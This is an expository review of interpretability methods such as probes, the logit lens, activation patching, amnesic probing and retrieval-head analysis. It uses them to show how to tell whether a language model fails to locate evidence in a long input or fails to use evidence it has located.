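# Telling failures to find evidence from failures to use it in neural networks

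## Two kinds of failure and the tools used to tell them apart

Neural networks that answer questions about supplied material (a document for a language model, a picture for a vision-language model) sometimes answer wrongly even though the material contains the answer. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of such networks, distinguish two kinds of failure. In a locating failure, the model does not pick out the relevant evidence. In a use failure, it picks out the evidence, but the evidence does not determine the answer as it should. Reports of use failures often include a stronger claim, that the model holds the right answer internally while it outputs a wrong one ("know but don't tell", in a phrase from the literature). This claim, the knows-but-misreports diagnosis, is much harder to test than to assert.

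Suppose a service manual contains the sentences "The pump has a warranty of 18 months" and "The valve has a warranty of 12 months". A user asks about the pump, and a language model answers "12". Two different failures could produce this same output. The model may have taken the figure from the valve's sentence, or it may have found the pump's sentence but still answered "12" because twelve-month warranties were common in its training text.

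The two errors need different repairs. Deleting the sentence about the valve fixes the first but not the second. For long inputs, Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, similarly recommends resolving conflicting statements before they reach the model and worrying less about length. This does not help when the error comes from a habit learned in training. Fixing that error requires strengthening the evidence's effect on the output or weakening the habit's. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, also describe two kinds of repair, making the evidence more available (for instance by restating it close to the question) and improving the route from the model's internal state to its output.

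Comparing answers under different inputs goes some way towards a diagnosis. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, scores a model on the same questions under four conditions: no evidence, the full document, passages from a search step, and the supporting evidence alone. The share of the possible benefit that the model recovers from the full document is then

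(S_full − S_none) / (S_isolated − S_none).

Two models can both score 0.60 on the full document but score 0.10 and 0.50 without any evidence. If the isolated evidence raises both to 0.90, the first model recovers 0.63 of that benefit on the full document and the second only 0.25. In the manual example, a right answer from the isolated sentence and a wrong one from the whole text would show that the model can use the sentence but that something in the surrounding text interferes. It would not show whether the model missed the sentence or found it and answered "12" anyway. Xia states explicitly that the method measures behaviour and does not identify the hidden computation.

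Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out locating failures by asking models to recite the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, recited it perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems padded to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on the padded problems fell by 24.2%. This suggests a use failure but doesn't establish one, because the model recited the evidence and solved the problems in separate runs, and a model that can find a passage when told to copy it may not have found it while solving the problem. Du and colleagues also hid the padding from the model's attention, so that it could read only the evidence and the question, and accuracy still dropped. Liu disputes that control because hiding text while keeping its place leaves long gaps unlike anything in the model's training. In Liu's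 own retrieval task, hiding the filler lowered one model's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Because the two failures are hard to distinguish from outside a model, researchers have begun to examine its internal computations.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

The models at issue are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token's position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, first through an attention module, which moves information between positions, and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

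h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention module's addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) After the last layer, an output matrix W_U turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary item, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, one can treat what each component adds to a logit as a vote and count the votes.

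*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that information added to the residual stream also stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. The vector can therefore carry information that no later component reads, which causes most of the difficulties with the knows-but-misreports diagnosis.

An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head splits into two halves. The first half settles where the head reads. With x for the residual-stream vectors at all positions, the attention weights are

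A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x).

W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query, W_K turns the vector at each available position into a key, and the dot product of query and key is a score. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. (Working models first divide the scores by the square root of the head's width.) The second half settles what the head writes. Its addition at position i is

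Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j,

where W_V extracts something from the vector at position j and W_O places it in the stream at position i. The query-key matrices affect only the weights, and the value-output matrices affect only the content that moves. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the algebra of a single head carries over to large ones.

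Suppose such a head is applied to the manual. At the end of the question, it gives a score of 4 to the token "18", 1 to "12" and 0 to "months". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the attention weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Suppose also that the value-output half copies numbers, so that full attention to a number adds 3 to its logit. The head then adds 2.81 to the logit for "18" and 0.14 to the logit for "12". If the rest of the network contributes equally to every token's logit, the model answers "18".

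Now suppose the rest of the network adds 4 to "12" because of a prior learned in training. The totals are then 2.81 for "18" and 4.14 for "12", so the model answers "12", with a probability of 0.79 if only these two tokens are counted. The head attended to the right token, but the prior outweighed its contribution. Sharper attention would not fix this, because raising the attention score from 4 to 10 brings the weight on "18" to almost 1, and the head still adds no more than 3. Stronger copying can fix the error. If full attention adds 5 instead of 3, the totals become 4.68 for "18" and 4.23 for "12", and the model answers "18".

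Removing the prior and swapping the two scores, so that "18" gets 1 and "12" gets 4, produces the locating failure. The head now adds 0.14 to "18" and 2.81 to "12". The model outputs the same wrong token as before, but this time correcting the scores is enough to fix it. In an intermediate case, both numbers score 4, so each gets a weight of just under 0.5 and the head adds the same amount to both. Liu argues that long inputs cause this kind of partial failure, because a thousand unrelated tokens with low scores take little weight from the evidence, while a handful of near-copies can halve its share.

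### Tools that read and tools that intervene

Researchers don't have labeled scores and votes for a real network, so they use five main tools instead. Probes, attention attribution and the logit lens only read the network's state, while activation patching and steering change it.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's hidden states while the network stays fixed. A linear probe predicts g(W h + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are the trained parameters, and g turns scores into probabilities. *Probing Classifiers (2021)*, a review of the method, traces it to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. To probe for the warranty, one would collect hidden states from many manuals, label each with the correct number, train the classifier on some and test it on the rest. Researchers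 report plain accuracy or the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. If the probe clearly beats chance, the answer is decodable from the hidden state. However, an expressive probe can do well by fitting noise, so Barez and colleagues advise training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy. A probe may also detect a related property instead of the intended one. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category succeeds by identifying the word itself.

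Attention attribution treats the attention weights A as a record of what the model read. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short prompt, then measured how much weight they still gave it when other text surrounded it. The task was to recall a four-digit code for a noun such as "river" among statements of the same form. Across 126,473 trials on five small models, the logarithm of the share of attention left on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variance in how far the right answer's log-probability fell, while the logarithm of the prompt length explained 2 to 8%. Liu did not intervene on the attention and calls this evidence predictive, not causal. High attention to the evidence also doesn't guarantee a right answer. In the toy head's case with the prior, the weight on "18" is 0.94 but the answer is wrong, which is possible because the weights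 record where a head reads but not how much its output affects the answer.

The logit lens applies the output matrix to a middle layer as if it were the last: logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ. It needs no training and gives something like a next-token prediction at each layer. In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B; the token C enters the lens's top twenty at layer 6 and ranks first only at the end. Suppose the lens ranks "18" first at some middle layer of the manual-reading model and "12" first at the output. This would not prove that the model had computed 18 as its answer and later replaced it, because a middle layer may not store information in the format that the output matrix expects, and the lens, like a probe, shows only what can be recovered. Even an accurate reading does not show why the answer failed to reach the output. Oliver, in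 *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, lists several possible reasons: a later attention head lowers the token's score, later layers never move the answer into the directions that the output matrix reads, the probability is split among different phrasings, or training to follow instructions or refuse requests changes the output. These causes would need quite different repairs, and the lens alone cannot distinguish them.

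Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another, and then looks at the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. In the clean run the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run it completes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that one component, say the output of a single head, takes its stored value from the clean run. If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the normalised recovery is

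(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the recovery is 3/5, or 0.6.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one ruins the output. If A or B alone is enough, breaking only one has no effect because the other still produces the output. Real models contain such backups, including heads that are normally inactive on a task but take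 over part of the work when an experimenter disables the usual ones. A patch without effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part, at least until someone has tried both directions. Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts. If they differ only in whether they name the Colosseum or the Eiffel Tower, patching picks out the components that process the landmark but misses those that determine that the answer should be a place.

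Steering adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state at a strength α set by the experimenter, giving h̃ = h + αv. The direction may be a probe's weight vector, or the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of inputs, such as requests that a model refuses and requests that it grants. Unlike patching, which inserts values the network produced on a real input, steering can push the hidden state to values that no input would produce. In the gold-target control, the experimenter looks up the right answer to each question and steers towards it. No working system could do this, since it would need the answer in advance, but the control shows how much an intervention at that site could achieve. If even the gold target changes few answers, the site is a poor place to intervene. If it changes many but the practical method changes few, the problem is in how the method chooses the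 direction.

### Decodable, used, correctable

These tools support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the right answer is decodable, meaning that a probe or a lens can recover it from the hidden states. A stronger claim is that the model causally uses the answer, so that changing it inside the model changes the output in the predicted way. The strongest is that acting on the answer corrects the error, which requires an intervention that turns wrong answers into right ones, leaves right answers alone, and doesn't require knowing the answer beforehand. Specialists are familiar with the difference between the first two claims, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it is causally used. But saying that a model "knows" the answer makes it very easy to confuse the two.

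A probe can accurately read information that the model doesn't use, as an example with a two-coordinate state shows. Suppose the output depends only on coordinate one: the model answers "18" if it is positive and "12" if it is negative. Coordinate one is always −0.5, a mild prior for "12". Coordinate two encodes the figure the manual lists for the pump, +1 for 18 months and −1 for 12. A probe on coordinate two is always right, but the model always answers "12", so it is wrong about every manual that lists 18 months. Patching coordinate two from an 18-month manual into the state for a 12-month manual changes that state from (−0.5, −1) to (−0.5, +1), but the answer is still "12". Erasing coordinate two, a test called amnesic probing, doesn't change the answer either. In a real network, an erasure without effect would be less conclusive, since a second copy of the information might exist elsewhere.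 This example has no second copy, so the erasure shows that the model doesn't use the information.

Karim and colleagues measure this gap with routing efficiency, the ratio of the information about the right answer in the output to that in the hidden state. If the two warranties are equally common, the toy state carries one bit and the output none, so the efficiency is zero. The measure correctly captures that information fails to reach the output, but it does not show whether coordinate two was ever a step on the way to an answer. It might be a step that failed, or a by-product that no later part of the network uses. "The model knows but misreports" seems a fair description of the first case at most.

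The toy state also shows how patching can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction like coordinate two causally disconnected, because its value differs between the inputs but nothing downstream uses it. They call a direction like coordinate one dormant, because it can change the output but has the same value for both inputs. Patching along the diagonal between the two, the direction (1, 1)/√2, changes the 12-month state from (−0.5, −1) to (0.5, 0) and flips the answer to "18". An experimenter who had found the diagonal by training it to change the output would report a causal representation of the warranty, although the patch created that connection and the network doesn't use the warranty without it.

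Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose checking for this by also copying the whole state from the other run, which involves no learning and transfers only what the network computed. In the toy case, this gives (−0.5, +1) and the answer "12", so its effect is zero. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has the opposite effect. The sum is exact in the toy case, where patching the diagonal raises coordinate one by 1, patching the perpendicular direction lowers it by 1, and patching the whole state leaves it unchanged. They also cite an example from outside toy cases, a published direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% on a measure where the whole state scores 100%.

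Finding a coordinate that controls the output is not enough to correct the model's errors. Coordinate one does control it, but steering that coordinate by +1 makes the model answer "18" for every manual, including those where "12" was right. A gold-target control would score perfectly at this site because the experimenter would choose the sign from the answer key. A real correction would have to read coordinate two and write the result into coordinate one. In a large model, someone must first find both coordinates and then do this without disturbing anything else. Barez and colleagues list the step from a validated mechanism to reliable control among the field's open problems. A successful correction is useful in practice, but it does not prove that the error had the cause the experimenter supposed. Makelov and colleagues explain how an edit to a model's weights can change a fact in its output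 by opening a dormant path, even where those weights never stored the fact.

### Why "first locate, then use" is only roughly true

Transformers interleave finding evidence and using it, rather than doing one and then the other, because attention occurs at every layer. The attention weights A depend on x, which from the second layer on includes everything that earlier layers have written. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways one head can build on another: an earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). The first two change where the later head reads. The evidence that layer 20 finds therefore depends on how earlier layers used the evidence they found.

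Some questions require a model to use one piece of evidence before it can find the next. Du and colleagues give the problem "x1 = 100, x2 = x1, x3 = x2 + 46, what is x3?" The statement x2 = x1 is relevant only once the reader knows that x3 depends on x2, and x1 = 100 becomes relevant only after that. When the experimenters inserted 25,000 spaces before a repetition of the question, a model wrote out the conditions correctly and derived that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2. In the written reasoning this is a failure to use evidence, but inside the network it could just as well be a failure to find it, if the heads active at the last line did not attend to the line where the model had written "100".

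Patching results have the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely. Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to recover the answer, but restoring only the head's output is not, because the neuron also depends on the word "Peace". The head is still necessary, since the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution. If the head had copied the wrong word, restoring the neuron would still have repaired the output, and a careless reader would have blamed the later layer and called the error a failure of use.

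The labels are therefore reliable only when applied to a specific place in the network. The claim that a model found the evidence but did not use it is too vague to test unless it names a layer and position. A testable version would be that the state at the last position in layer 20 carried the pump's figure, but later layers did not turn it into the answer. Researchers can test this by patching that figure at that layer and position and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

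## Long documents: probes locate evidence that the answer misses

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether the position of evidence in a long input affects language models' accuracy. They gave the models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were close matches from a search system. Accuracy was usually highest when the right passage came first or last and lowest when it came in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it saw only the right passage and 56.1% when it saw no passages. When the right passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, its accuracy could fall below 56.1%.

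A second task used random strings instead of prose. The model saw a list of up to 300 key-value pairs, in which every key and value was a string of 32 random hexadecimal digits, and had to return the value for one key. Claude-1.3 hardly ever failed, but GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the relevant pair was in the middle. These models read from left to right, so when the question comes last they process the whole list without knowing which key matters. When Liu and colleagues put the question before the list as well as after it, the models solved the task almost perfectly, but the same change did little for the Wikipedia questions. Knowing the key in advance helped the models find a matching string, but the errors on the Wikipedia questions came either from a harder search or from a failure to use what the search had found.

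Models from 2026 still lose accuracy in the middle, though less regularly. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports such drops for maths word problems. In 8,000-token prompts, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine tested models to within 4 points (two of the 50 problems per condition) of their accuracy when the problem stood at the end. At 64,000 tokens, the second copy did much the same for two of four models but left the other two 10 and 12 points short. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models now usually do better at the end of the input than at the start. The pattern also depends on the task. On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy was lowest mid-document for word and paragraph tasks but highest there when models had to fill in a missing sentence. *Layer-wise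 Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work that found the effect marginal in practical search settings, where the position of a misleading passage matters just as much.

Models differ more on very long inputs. *The Position Curse* (2026) describes a test that embeds up to eight identical requests in a long synthetic conversation and asks the model for the reply to a specific one, such as the third. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) reports scores near a million tokens of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three models now have successors.

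### A probe for the position of the evidence

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that miss the evidence in their answers had located it internally. They reused the two tasks from 2023, with 100 key-value pairs or 30 documents, on three small open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. They placed the evidence at one of 11 evenly spaced positions from first to last, with 10,000 prompts for each position. For all 110,000 prompts, they recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer, just before the model begins its answer. They then trained one linear probe per layer to predict which of the 11 positions held the evidence. The test prompts shared no pairs or documents with the training prompts, and random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

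On the key-value task, the best layer's probe always identified the position almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong value or denied that the key was in the list. On the document task, the probes were less accurate, but the best layer's probe was still more accurate than the model's answers at every position. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models "know but don't tell".

The probes also showed at which layers the position became decodable. On the key-value task, probe accuracy rose steadily and became perfect at layer 13, though it rose later for pairs in the middle of the list than for those at the ends. On the document task, probe accuracy for documents in the middle peaked late and then declined. Lu and colleagues repeated this task with 35, 40, 45 and 50 documents. For each position where probe accuracy exceeded 60%, they compared the layer at which it peaked with the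 share of questions the model answered correctly. The model answered fewer questions correctly at positions with a later peak, and a slope that steep would arise by chance less than once in 20,000 times.

In an appendix, Lu and colleagues used the logit lens to track the score of the right answer's first token through the layers. The score hardly rose before layer 20, wherever the document was placed, and peaked at layer 31. The position probes mostly peaked earlier, around layer 18, where the logit lens does not yet show the answer. The answer may still be present at that depth, but this measurement does not support that idea.

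### What the position does and does not reveal

In the key-value task, some component of the model must have compared the key in the question with the keys in the list and passed on a result. The keys are random, so the last token itself doesn't reveal the position, and a linear probe could not make the comparison from a single vector. The document result is weaker, because the right passage might stand out from the others for reasons unrelated to the question. One could check this by keeping the same documents, asking a question that a different one answers, and seeing whether the probe's prediction switches to that document.

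However, a model could represent where the evidence is without having extracted the answer from it. In the service manual, a probe could identify the pump's sentence as the third one even if the model had never extracted the "18". Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that knowing where a document is differs from being able to quote from it. Their result therefore suggests a use failure at most, because the knows-but-misreports diagnosis requires the right answer to be inside the model, and they did not probe for it.

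Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, adapted the method to look for content. Their lists paired ten-digit keys with numbers, and their probes predicted the first digit of the key that the model should output next. For a plain lookup, the digit became decodable in early layers. When the model had to find the key whose number fell within a given range, the digit became decodable much later, at about the same depth as the answer to a small arithmetic problem. When three keys matched, the probes could decode the first key from the hidden state just before the first output, from about layer 14 on, but the second and third were hard to decode from that state at any layer. GPT-4o solved 38% of the range lookups among 100 pairs, and all of them when prompted to judge every item in turn. Its hidden states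 are not public, so the probes were run on other models. In these harder lookups, the models seem not to have computed the answer by the time they must give it, which a probe for position could not have shown.

The comparison also favors the probe. The probe chooses among 11 options after training on many thousands of labeled examples, and only the best layer counts. The model has to write out a string of 32 digits without any training on the task. If it splits the string into 20 tokens and copies each correctly with probability 0.99, it gets the whole string right only 82% of the time. Copying errors alone would then account for a gap of 18 points. These errors are use failures by definition, but "know but don't tell" suggests a different kind of failure.

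Average accuracies on the document task also leave unclear how often the probe locates the evidence when the model answers wrongly. Suppose the probe is right on 99 of 100 prompts and the model on 80. The probe must then locate the evidence in at least 19 of the 20 prompts the model gets wrong. If the probe is right on 80 and the model on 60, all 20 probe errors could fall among the model's 40 errors, so the probe may locate the evidence in as few as 20 of those 40. Some later studies avoid this problem by scoring the probe only on prompts the model gets wrong.

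Most importantly, Lu and colleagues did not intervene on anything. A head that reads the right pair may bring back a trace of the pair's position along with its value, and the rest of the network may not use that trace. There is some reason to suspect this, because *The Position Curse* found that language models struggle to fetch the last few items of a list when asked for them by position, so models do not readily work with position on request. But the models and the task differ from Lu and colleagues', so this is only a hint.

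The late peaks could also mean that the model locates the document too slowly. If it needs 25 of its 32 layers to find the right document, only seven remain for extracting the answer. The error would then come from slow locating, and calling it a failure to tell would misidentify the cause. Position and the number of documents might also make documents harder to find and, for an unrelated reason, harder to use. The correlation compares positions with each other, so it cannot rule this out. The peak layer is also a noisy measure, because when a probe's accuracy stays near 100% over many layers, tiny fluctuations determine which layer is highest. The first layer at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold would better measure when the model has found the document.

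### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Well before anyone probed long documents, researchers argued about what probe accuracy shows. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "ran" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

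A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second can learn almost any labels, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy can also mislead when comparing layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

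The method has critics. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. Random tags depend on the identity of the word, and the hidden states contain that identity, so a high control score may not mean that the probe itself learned the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

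Lu and colleagues' probes would probably pass a control task, because they are linear and the test prompts contain new documents, so memorising each document's label would not help. A newer kind of control suits their late-peak result better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Earlier states recover it more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state is. The control shuffles the labels among states from the same point in the reasoning. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B, so they detect more than how early a state is. An equivalent control for long documents would compare questions with the evidence in the same position and test whether the model gets them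 wrong when it finds the evidence late.

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is decodable. To find out whether a model uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it. They trained a linear probe for a property and, for a probe with weight vector w of length 1, deleted that direction from every hidden state:

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

A second direction may carry the same property, so they trained a new probe on the altered states, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label. (*Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether information is necessary.) Then they had the model, BERT, predict words from the altered states. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, because deleting directions does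 damage regardless of what information those directions carry.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's final states clearly contain information about where phrases start, but removing it does not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information lowers prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by about 4. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removal hurt prediction.

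Some information may have survived the removal in a form that linear probes miss. BERT may also have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The result also depends on whether the word that BERT has to predict is hidden. When they hid it, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did.

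In the key-value task, amnesic probing would delete the position from the last token's state at, say, layer 13. If the model then returned fewer correct values than after a random deletion, it would be using the position to answer. If nothing changed, the probes were most likely reading a by-product. Editing the position, as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) did with grammatical information, would be more informative still. One could change the state to indicate pair 70 instead of pair 30, and a model that uses the position should then return the value of pair 70. If it did, "located but not used" would become a claim about specific layers that one could test on the cases the model gets wrong.

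### Splitting an error rate from outside

Xia's comparison of four input conditions needs no access to hidden states. The scores below are for Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on 200 synthetic questions and 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages.

| Condition | Synthetic | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.008 | 0.301 |
| Full document | 0.526 | 0.689 |
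| Passages from search | 0.993 | 0.558 |
| Isolated evidence | 0.995 | 0.795 |

The score gives partial credit for overlapping words, but this example treats it as the share of right answers. On HotpotQA with the full document, the model gets 31.1% of the questions wrong. It gets 20.5% wrong even when it sees only the evidence, so that share of the error doesn't come from searching a long text. The remaining 10.6 points appear only when other text surrounds the evidence. With passages from search, the model gets 44.2% wrong, 23.7 points more than with the evidence alone. Much of that increase probably comes from the search step, which kept only three passages and often missed one that the question needed. Without the evidence, the model can still answer 30.1% of the questions from memory, so the full document adds a net 38.8 points to reach 68.9%. On the synthetic task, the model gets only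 0.5% wrong with isolated evidence, and the surrounding text adds 46.9 points of error.

This arithmetic depends on three assumptions. The first is that the questions the model misses with isolated evidence are a subset of those it misses with the full document. We know only that the averages differ by 10.6 points, and the surrounding text could have changed 15% of the answers from right to wrong and 4.4% from wrong to right. The second is that isolated evidence is the best possible input. For another model, Qwen2.5-14B, the synthetic score was 0.975 with passages from search and 0.903 with isolated evidence, so the ceiling was too low. The third is that a model can still draw on its memory when documents are present, which GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to do when it scored lower with passages than without them. A fairer baseline is the prompt in *Mixing Matters* (2026), which includes the usual misleading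 documents and omits only the right one.

The split also assumes that the model received the whole document. In Xia's test of length, Qwen2.5-14B recovered 0.999 of the possible benefit at 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B came within 0.02 of these figures at the two greatest lengths. At 32,000 tokens, all three models got almost no benefit from evidence in the first eight tenths of the document, about half or slightly less from evidence in the ninth tenth, and most or all of it from evidence in the last tenth. If only about the last 4,800 tokens had counted, the expected values at the three longer lengths would be 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15. Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens and left the longest documents out of the main comparison for fear of truncation. Still, models from two different families are unlikely to share so exact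 a limit by chance, and the pattern is what we would expect if the software had cut off the start of the prompt. Truncation would be a trivial locating failure that the four scores can't separate from a real one, but counting the tokens that reached the model would show whether it happened.

Even with complete prompts, the four scores do not separate locating failures from use failures, so Xia also asked the models to cite their evidence. Automatic rules labelled a wrong answer with irrelevant citations as a locating failure. They labelled a wrong answer with the right citations as a use failure, either a failure to combine the passages or an answer in the wrong final form. In a check of 300 wrong answers, these labels matched the final human labels on only 154. The rules labelled 74 answers as failures to combine passages, while the human judges labelled 16 that way. Two human annotators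 agreed with each other on 213 answers, so people can recognise the categories to some extent, but the rules are too crude to diagnose a single answer.

### When the model can recite the evidence

The largest drop in the recital experiments by Du and colleagues came from a simple task, in which the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. With 30,000 tokens of essays between evidence and question, Mistral-7B could still recite the whole list 99% of the time, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%. To compute the sum, the model has to pick out three of the 50 lines, and copying the list line after line does not test that search. The drop may therefore partly reflect a failure to find evidence, not only a failure to use it.

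The multiple-choice problems, where Llama's recital did not get worse at all with length, are better evidence, because the model needs the problem description as a whole. On grade-school maths problems, by contrast, Llama lost 12.3 points in accuracy and 10.1 in recital, which leaves little for a use failure to explain. (The recital had to match the original exactly, so some of the failed ones may have been harmless slips.)

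Du and colleagues also replaced the essays with blank spaces and put the spaces before the evidence, so that the question came directly after the evidence. With 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost about 19 points on the multiple-choice problems. Neither competing text nor the distance between evidence and question can explain this loss, so it is probably their best case for an effect of length itself. The effect is much smaller in larger models. With the same number of spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the multiple-choice problems and none on the sums, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the maths problems.

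As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model recite the relevant evidence first, then answer from the recital alone in a new, short prompt. On maths problems with 26,250 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a question-answering test with 32,000 tokens, it raised GPT-4o's from 68.4% to 72.4%. But the method would help with either kind of failure, because a short prompt makes the evidence both easier to find and easier to use, as does a second copy of the evidence at the end of the prompt. To learn which failure occurred, researchers have to intervene on the parts of the network that carry text from the evidence to the answer. The best-studied candidates are attention heads known as retrieval heads.

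## Attention heads that fetch text, and what happens when they are disabled

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, an experimenter inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the test to find attention heads that copy text from the input into the answer, then disables those heads to see what the model can no longer do. These experiments are the strongest causal evidence so far that language models have a separate mechanism for locating evidence.

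### Scoring heads by what they copy

A model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, Wu and colleagues check which input token a head attends to most. The head gets credit if that token lies inside the needle and matches the token that the model outputs. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set that head h copies in this way, the head's retrieval score is

|g_h ∩ k| / |k|.

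Suppose the needle is "warranty of 18 months", counted as four tokens, and the model reproduces it. As the model writes "warranty", "18" and "months", a head attends most to the same word in the needle, but as the model writes "of", the head attends most to the first token of the prompt. The head's score is 3/4, or 0.75. If it had attended most to the "months" in the valve's sentence instead of the needle's, its score would be 0.5.

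The score counts only the most-attended token, so an attention weight of 0.3 can count the same as one of 0.99. The score also depends on the output. If the head attends to "18" but a strong prior makes the model write "12", the head scores nothing, just as if it had attended to the wrong sentence. The score is therefore suited to finding heads that usually copy, but a low score on a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to find the evidence or failed to use it.

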